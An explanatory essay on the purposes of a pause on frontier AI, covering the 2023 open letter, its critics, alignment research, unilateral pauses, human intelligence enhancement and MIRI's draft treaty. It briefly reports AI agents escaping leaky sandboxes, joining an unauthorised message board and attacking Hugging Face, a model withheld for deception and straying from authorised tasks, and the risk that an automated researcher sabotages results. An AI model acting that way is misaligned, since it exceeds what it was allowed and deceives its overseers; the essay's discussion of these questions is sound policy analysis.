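# What a pause on frontier AI would be for: alignment research, governance, human enhancement or a ban

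## What is a pause, and what were the first calls for one meant to achieve?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A pause is any deliberate stop to that work, whatever its length. Most calls for a pause come from people who worry about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They doubt that anyone will solve alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend) before such a system exists. They think the result could be permanent loss of human control or extinction.

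Proposals for a pause differ in what would stop, who would stop, and what would end the pause. Some would stop only the training of models above a certain size, while others would also stop the research that makes smaller models stronger. The pause might apply to one company, to all the leading companies, or to every laboratory in the world under a treaty. It may end on a set date or when a condition is met, or it may have no end. A halt is a pause with no end date, which international agreement keeps in force until the world meets stated conditions. A permanent ban is one that its supporters never mean to lift. In a conditional pause, a company or government promises to stop only if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing.

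Supporters also differ on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question, "Pause to do what?" Some want time for alignment research, the science of controlling AI, to catch up with the science of building it. Some want time to establish governance through new laws, regulators and treaties. Others want to raise human intelligence first, by biological means or by reproducing a person's brain in a computer, because they doubt that people as they are now can solve alignment. Still others want a ban, with no plan to resume development.

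### Why safety researchers rarely asked for one

Before 2023, researchers who feared that AI might wipe out humanity mostly tried to solve alignment before somebody built a dangerous system. They hardly discussed slowing down the building. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described the attitude from inside. The people around her would happily take on the design of a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but they thought it delusional to try to get enough people to leave the dangerous machine unbuilt. (She added that she had a one-person view of a large community.)

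The reasons Grace had collected against slowing AI were mainly strategic. Safety-minded people would slow AI mostly in the United States and at the more careful companies, so somebody reckless would get there first. Coordinating the whole world looked hopeless. Campaigning against AI progress would also antagonise researchers at AI companies, many of them friends, whose goodwill the safety community thought it needed. Others told her that a delay would only postpone the same death by a few years, or that safety research works best just before the dangerous system arrives, so any slowing should be saved for then. Grace also suspected some less respectable motives, such as hoping AI would arrive in time to extend one's own life.

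She replied, in part, that restraint is ordinary. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without any explicit agreement, countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though either might have made them more competitive. These examples show that societies can leave a valuable technology alone for decades, but they are weaker evidence about a technology in which the largest companies are already investing heavily.

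Grace analyzed the arms race in more detail. In the textbook version, a player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds more than the other takes the other's ten units, so building is the better move whatever the other side does. Grace added a chance that, if anyone builds, everyone loses ten units and nobody collects the winnings. If that chance is 50%, a player who builds alone gets −1 on average, and a player who builds when the other side also builds gets −6. A player who doesn't build gets −10 if the other side builds and 0 if it doesn't. Each side therefore does best by copying the other.

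Grace's example assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe. With her payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance is below 45%, and no sensible player builds if it is above 90%. Many people who take the risk seriously put it well under 45%, which counts against her argument if those payoffs are right. But Grace said that she had made the numbers up, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as a research bill. If the loss is 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8% while the upper one stays at 90%. Between the two, mutual restraint is stable if each side expects the other to hold back, but it fails if either expects the other to build. The toy model doesn't show which of these the real world is like. It does show that "they'll build it anyway" is an assumption about the other side's expectations, which people can sometimes change by talking to them.

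Grace was much less specific about what the time would be for. She wrote that even a couple of years would allow more safety research and policy work, and that geopolitics and public opinion can shift considerably in that time. Each extra year also gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a small fraction of them needs to be spent on something useful. She left open whether safety research would gain more from slowing AI now or later, and she only tentatively supported slowing it at all. Her main claim was that people should stop dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

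### The letter of March 2023

Three months later the idea reached the general public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to pause training for at least six months on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and two of the most prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Communications of the ACM noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign.

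The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a narrow pause that would have affected only the very few developers able to train something larger than GPT-4. Most AI research and every system already on the market would have been exempt. The letter did not define "more powerful". The FAQ suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. All the key developers had to take part, in a way that outsiders could verify. If they could not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

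The end point of the pause is less clear than the six-month figure suggests. The signatories also wrote that nobody should develop powerful AI before there is good reason for confidence that it will do good and that its risks will be "manageable". Nothing guarantees that anyone can meet this condition in six months, or even in decades. A signatory who took it seriously was endorsing something close to a halt, while one who read only the headline was endorsing a six-month break.

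The letter also had two purposes. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, developers were to help policymakers build up governance much faster. The list here was long:

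- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

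Whether six months could have been enough for the safety half depends on what one means by a protocol. Labs and auditors could probably have agreed in that time on which tests to run before and during training, and on which results should make a lab stop. But the signatories also wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which required a scientific result by the same deadline. The same letter describes systems that nobody, including their creators, can understand, predict or reliably control, and a procedure for testing such systems does not supply the missing understanding.

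The organisers knew that six months was too short for the governance measures. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that these would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Bengio told a press conference that six months would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The institute hoped a pause would channel political will and get competing companies to coordinate. On that reading, the six months were mainly a way to begin something longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

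No company paused. Anthony Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote a year later in *The Pause Letter* that companies had, if anything, sped up, making vast investments in infrastructure to train still larger systems. He reported more progress on governance. President Biden had issued an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the first global AI safety summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to these measures. The EU law, at least, was already under way in March 2023, since the institute says in its FAQ that it had supported it. Aguirre still found the most powerful systems "largely ungoverned", with little or no legal liability when people misuse them to harm others.

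Governments had begun on the governance half without a pause, but had not got far. Aguirre concluded that safety would have to come "from the outside", meaning from lawmakers, whereas the letter had called on the labs first and on governments only as a fallback. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute had also dropped the six-month period and was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely.

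### Present harms and hypothetical ones

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter's first footnote opens with a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered within days. The summary of the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to what people and corporations do with automated systems. It therefore calls for regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The four agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarking, but called these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited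 their research*). Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns are compatible. In its FAQ, it listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers as harms that AI of any capacity can cause, and noted its support for regulation aimed at them.

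This reply works well for the governance measures, since liability, audits and watermarks would help someone whom a biased system harms today. But it is a poor argument for the pause itself, which was designed to leave GPT-4 and all weaker systems in use. Someone concerned only about harm from existing systems had little reason to want a pause, except as a way to get the governance measures passed.

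### LeCun and Ng: no good purpose at all

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep-learning project Google Brain, shared part of that complaint. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023), he thanked Bender for a line-by-line analysis of how the letter fed AI hype. But he and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted AI to advance faster. In an online conversation in April 2023, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun said that holding back research would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make AI better and safer. He argued that governments should instead regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft. He also thought it was too early to plan the safety of human-level AI, which he compared to designing seatbelts for a car that does not exist. Ng asked what a six-month pause now would achieve if human-level AI is fifty years away. He preferred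 to put more effort into safety research while development continued.

Ng also rejected the letter-writers' favourite precedent, the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Biologists had stopped the experiments, and a conference at Asilomar in 1975 then wrote rules for resuming them safely. Ng said containment was sensible in that case because there was a real danger that a new disease would escape, but he saw no realistic way for an AI to escape.

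Russell answered in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. The text supports him, since it states that the letter does not call for a pause on AI development in general. LeCun's distinction between research and products also fails to support his case against the letter. Later in the same conversation, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, and that stopping product development was at least an open question. By his own classification, much of what the letter would have stopped was therefore product development, which he was willing to regulate.

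Ng's argument about time is better, but it depends on dangerous systems being fifty years away. If they were five years away, six months would be a tenth of the time left.

By autumn 2026, the people asking for a slowdown had changed. In July, AI researchers asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

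LeCun and Ng have barely changed their views. Ng called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said that the industry stokes them for publicity and to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies hype fear to get rules that keep out new entrants, and had put the chance of extinction from AI at about one in 10 million over a century. The charge of self-interest has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and it fits 2026 better than it fits the 2023 letter, which the heads of the biggest AI companies declined to sign.

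LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, spoke against slowing down in Seoul in October. The Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) says he argued that AI advances gradually and on many fronts, so no system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that present AI only reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because those are two of the main skills AI research needs, and progress is most likely to stop being gradual if AI speeds up AI research.

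LeCun also told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the year's rogue AI incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He said the agents had done what their operators asked and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause. But if leading labs cannot build a sound sandbox, and the incidents were "totally preventable", as he says, that is an argument for the audited safety protocols that the 2023 signatories wanted labs to write during a pause.

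## Could alignment research make use of the time?

Even with sound sandboxes and audited protocols, nobody would yet know how to align a superintelligence. A pause for alignment research is a bet that researchers would learn how while the systems they study are not advancing.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself on this, makes the basic case for giving them that time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he distinguishes the ability to make new AI systems safe from the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Safety work is slow, and if developers at any stage have too little time to make sure that the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, humanity dies. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Some grant that there are realistic scenarios in which only significant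 restraint saves humanity. If they oppose restraint anyway, then for those scenarios "our plan is to die".

How much time alignment research needs depends on who does it. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow". He puts much of his hope in automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work. Many copies of a model can work day and night, so they could do far more research in a month than people do now. They would still need some months, and they would have to be trustworthy, since a model with goals of its own could hand over subtly flawed results.

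Relying on automated alignment research also rules out the simplest kind of pause, an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development. Carlsmith points out that such a shutdown can stop the alignment research too. The researchers would have to keep the best existing models and a great deal of computing power, and somebody would have to make sure they didn't use either to build a stronger model.

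One proposal for doing this comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor checking, and then move much of it away from capabilities research. In its example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%, so safety researchers could have nearly three times as much as before. Most of the freed computing power goes to paying customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. That makes the plan easier for a company to accept, but it allows much less alignment research than the freed computing power could support.

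### Would researchers be stuck with the wrong models?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the main objection in September 2023, during a debate week on pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. She argued that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so one may be unable to flourish while the other stands still.

Her evidence came from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when people working on alignment had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They did theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments, and she thought very little of it helped. Useful methods arrived with large models. Her leading example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier "winter", in which plausible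 but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

Some readers replied that RLHF only teaches a model to play a nicer character, and that the model's goals may be as alien as before. They also pointed out that the early theorists' failure is weak evidence against theory, because if alignment is as hard as those theorists believed, they were unlikely to succeed anyway. David Manheim, who also took part in the debate week, said that Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made, in which a few countries pause briefly and then lift every limit. Manheim wanted large models restricted until somebody shows that they are safe.

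The comparison with the years before 2020 has a bigger problem. Researchers then had no large models, while a pause would leave them with whatever models exist when it starts. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, and one at the end of 2026 would leave them with models of the generation that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Dario Amodei draws the line in about the same place. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He has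 an interest in this conclusion, since he runs a company that spent those three years building the models. But Belrose's argument implies roughly the same conclusion once models are good enough to study.

Her objection now applies only to the step from today's models to stronger ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, offers some evidence on how far alignment training carries over. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the scores, but it did not help on separate audits. The researchers learned something useful about which kind of training carries over without needing the newest model.

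Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models on Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's observation partly supports a pause, since researchers could spend a long time studying why the training fails to spread in existing models. But both results concern the same model in different situations. Neither shows whether a method that works on one model will work on a much more capable successor, and someone eventually has to build the successor to find out. So alignment research could probably make better use of several pauses, with a small and closely watched increase in capability between them, than of one long pause at a fixed level.

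### Stop now, or just before the dangerous systems?

If research is worth more on models closer to the dangerous ones, there is a case for saving the pause until later. Katja Grace had already heard that argument in 2022. It came up again in September 2026, when US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate stop in *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), citing Dwarkesh Patel's description of the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had got onto a message board without authorisation and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Sanders also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

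Patel answered that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), he would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems start improving AI faster and faster. The pause would have to ensure that the systems about to start the explosion are "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors". The last condition explains why he would wait, since present models may not yet be good enough to do most alignment research. He also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a global pause, so whoever resumed would have far more hardware and progress could jump. Carlsmith lists this build-up among the ways restraint could do harm. An agreement that also limited new data centres would reduce it.

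Two months later Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who wants to stop sooner. Christiano helped invent RLHF, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's (2026) summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, going ahead as fast as possible carries a 50% chance of a disastrous end.

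Christiano wants labs to pause algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building and training models, until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a lab built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Slowing down would then be too risky for the lab, even if it saw its models going badly wrong.

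Securing data centres is a different use of the time, and Belrose's objection doesn't apply to it because it doesn't require a stronger model. The need for security also weakens Patel's plan to wait. A lab can only pause at the last moment if thieves can't steal its models during the pause, so the security work has to be done beforehand.

Christiano is not very hopeful about alignment. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. If so, much alignment research will happen late whatever anyone does now, and an early pause is useful mainly because it makes a later one possible.

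### How much time can one side buy?

A developer that is ahead can slow down and work on safety until rivals catch up, which is called burning a lead. It can do this without anyone else's agreement, but Carlsmith notes that it gains only as much time as it is ahead. For a single company, that may be very little. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic plans to do this and that its lead would be less than a month.

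The essayist Scott Alexander nevertheless wants to keep the option open. In "Against SURA", he attacked the position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and a country should restrict AI even if its rivals don't.

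Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). If both fail, he wants careful companies to be ahead so that they can use their lead to make their systems safe, which they couldn't do if they had already dropped out of the race.

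Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may not happen and that a fallback is worth having, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks milder versions of stopping and speaking out probably help the fallback too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it is in practice the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate the race, since both have the good side build powerful AI as fast as it can. He has a point about the period before the lead exists, because a company that speeds up to gain a month, and makes its rivals speed up too, may well have less time in total than if it had not sped up.

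Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander picked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff who worked on them to alignment and products, and invites others to join the pause. If nobody does, it resumes. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving admits that deciding when to resume is hard, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about other people's intentions, and companies seldom do that.

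An offer like this makes sense if the race resembles Grace's game, in which each side does best by copying the other. In Carlsmith's two-country version, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by ten points if the rival is rushing anyway, but raises it by forty if the rival is holding back. Carlsmith acknowledges that a visible stop won't sway a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary.

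If China does not join a pause, the United States could still use up its lead by pausing alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The gap may have changed since, and it is hard to measure because companies keep their strongest models private.

Suppose American developers lead China by seven months and slow to a fraction *s* of China's speed. China then catches up after 7/(1 − *s*) months, which is seven months if the Americans stop completely and fourteen if they go at half speed. But in those fourteen months the Americans also do seven months' worth of development, so they gain only seven months of extra time, the same as if they had stopped. A milder slowdown spreads the same extra time over a longer period.

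The true limit could be higher if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, because an American pause would slow them down too. The limit could be close to zero if they can steal the weights of those models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He still wants to slow down, and one of his proposals is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help develop its successors.

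In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so such a slowdown probably requires a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

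The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much delay various measures would cause:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
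| A 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, built by people who expect AI to automate its own development soon. If the figures are even roughly right, which activities are paused matters more than the length of the pause. The table's first row suggests that pausing large training runs, as the 2023 letter proposed, would now achieve almost nothing if the rest of the research continued.

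A seven-month lead is long enough for Amodei's waiting period, but not for the 15% cap or the year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk. To get a whole year, the United States would need China's cooperation or a longer lead. Amodei wants to pursue both, through talks and export controls, but Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would be enough.

Automation could allow more alignment research to be done during a pause. If AI systems worked ten times as fast as people do now, for example, they could do almost six years of research at the present rate in seven months. Lifland has allowed for this and still doubts that a solution is a year or two away, describing the companies' plans for automated safety research as "nebulous". So the dispute over how long a pause must be is largely about how much research AI systems could do and how far anyone could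 trust their results.

### Promising to stop later

A responsible scaling policy is a company's published rule that ties further development to safeguards, and it may include stopping. It is a conditional pause that addresses timing by naming the danger signs in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, made the case for such policies in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He would have liked the whole world to pause at once, but he didn't expect it to, and he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. He thought a conditional promise was a good compromise because people who considered the danger remote could also agree to stop if tests showed it had arrived.

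Siméon Campos replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies never said how much risk was acceptable, and that their name makes scaling the default. Another weakness is that a company can change its own promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but that condition is much harder to meet than a missing safeguard.

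OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes hold back a finished product. In September 2026 Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The standards evidently had some force, but OpenAI did not stop development, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A rule about releases would also let a company keep using a shelved model internally to speed up its own research, whereas Amodei's waiting period would prevent that for two or three months at a time.

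## Why would some use the time to make humans more intelligent?

Safeguards, waiting periods and automated alignment research all depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is safe enough to build on. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people as they are now can do that. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent most of its history working on alignment, and he wants to raise human intelligence before anyone relies on a solution to alignment.

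Yudkowsky argued for a long halt first. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he called a six-month moratorium better than none, but said six months would not make any plan for survival possible. More than 60 years had passed between the first ideas about artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thought making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could take at least half as long.

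He instead wanted an indefinite moratorium on all large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The limit on computing power would fall as training methods improved, and countries would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two days later, he added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal.

The essay did not mention making people smarter. Yudkowsky did consider one exception to the moratorium, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but he would have dropped it if it complicated anything.

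MIRI changed its priorities too. In April 2024 Stewart, a new member of its communications team, reported that MIRI now put public communication and policy first. It hoped for agreements to hold back frontier AI for "a very long time", until the world found a realistic way forward. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It still supported some of that research, but according to a MIRI post from the same year, which Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, believed humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability".

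### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They explain what they would do after a shutdown in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website. Together with the TIME essay, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. Developers must align superintelligence on the first critical try, because a failure would kill everyone who could correct it.
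2. Present researchers cannot reliably tell which ideas will work before they test them. Alchemists were just as convinced that they could make gold.
3. AI cannot safely make that judgement for them. A system clever enough to solve the problem would be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
4. So people who are better at judging ideas have to come first.

Carlsmith rejects the claim about AI. He agrees that a failure could be final, but he would move forward in stages, each with its own safety standard. Researchers would then only have to decide whether a somewhat stronger model could be trusted with the next piece of work, rather than judge a superintelligence all at once.

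Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones are more likely to be dangerous. They concede that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble, so the two sides disagree mostly about how likely it is to work.

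The fourth step also has a weakness, because nobody has yet observed the kind of person it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. But Einstein also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that led nowhere. His example shows that a genius can be right early about one problem, but not that a genius can reliably tell when he is right.

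### The routes in 2026

*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage for their children. For example, Nucleus Genomics, a startup backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, lets couples select embryos by estimated IQ. Its model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, though critics question the model's accuracy (Radar Digital, *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, 2026).

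If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the top embryo gains about seven IQ points over picking one at random. If the gain is real and every family did this, people with an IQ above 160 would be about six times as common as they are now. There would be many more brilliant researchers, but few of them would be smarter than Einstein.

Editing could go further, because it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Raising intelligence would be far harder than repairing a single faulty gene, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects.

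Enhancing adults would be quicker, since nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. But no established treatment makes a healthy adult much more intelligent, and many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that biotechnology researchers have told them of promising near-term approaches. They don't name these approaches, and they call it "very uncertain" whether such a plan would work.

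The remaining route is whole brain emulation, reproducing a particular person's working brain in a computer. It requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running the result as a model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al., 2025) describes substantial progress on all three. Models of a roundworm reproduce some of its behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known circuit dynamics. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish each neuron's individual signals.

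Simulations on large computer clusters have approached the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons, so they don't reproduce any particular person's brain. Carlsmith thinks trustworthy human emulations are still far off. He notes that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large effort could bring them sooner, especially with help from AI. An emulation could be copied and run faster than a biological brain. Even so, he expects safe automated alignment researchers to arrive first.

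### How long would it take?

Carlsmith expects the biological routes to need "more than a decade". For embryos, a rough sum comes out much longer:

| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Research, until doctors can safely create strongly enhanced embryos | 5 years | 20 years |
| The children grow up and train | 20 years | 25 years |
| They solve alignment | 5 years | 20 years |
| Total | 30 years | 65 years |

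Only the middle row is reasonably certain. The other rows are guesses, although Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that many enhanced researchers might need years or decades to do the work. A treatment for adults would remove most of the time in the middle row and reduce the total to perhaps 10 to 40 years.

The plan also achieves very little if the halt ends early. On the fast schedule, the oldest enhanced children would be about ten if the halt broke down after fifteen years. If the time had gone to alignment research instead, researchers would at least have fifteen years of results.

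Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer. He doubts it could do so for decades, mainly because algorithms improve. At the recent rate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an illicit project with a tenth of the computing power of a leading developer that had paused would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, since fewer people would work on algorithms and they would have less computing power.

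A long delay also has risks. Carlsmith uses an illustrative figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which adds up to about 3% over thirty years. Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligence built under present conditions would kill everyone, would easily accept that risk. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, and thinks that five years of automated research could remove most of it, would have less reason to accept it.

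### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement meant to last as long as necessary, potentially decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. People could keep using today's AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

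The draft also bans research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years, and to a home computer a year or two later. A thirty-year halt therefore depends much more on the research ban than on the chip limit.

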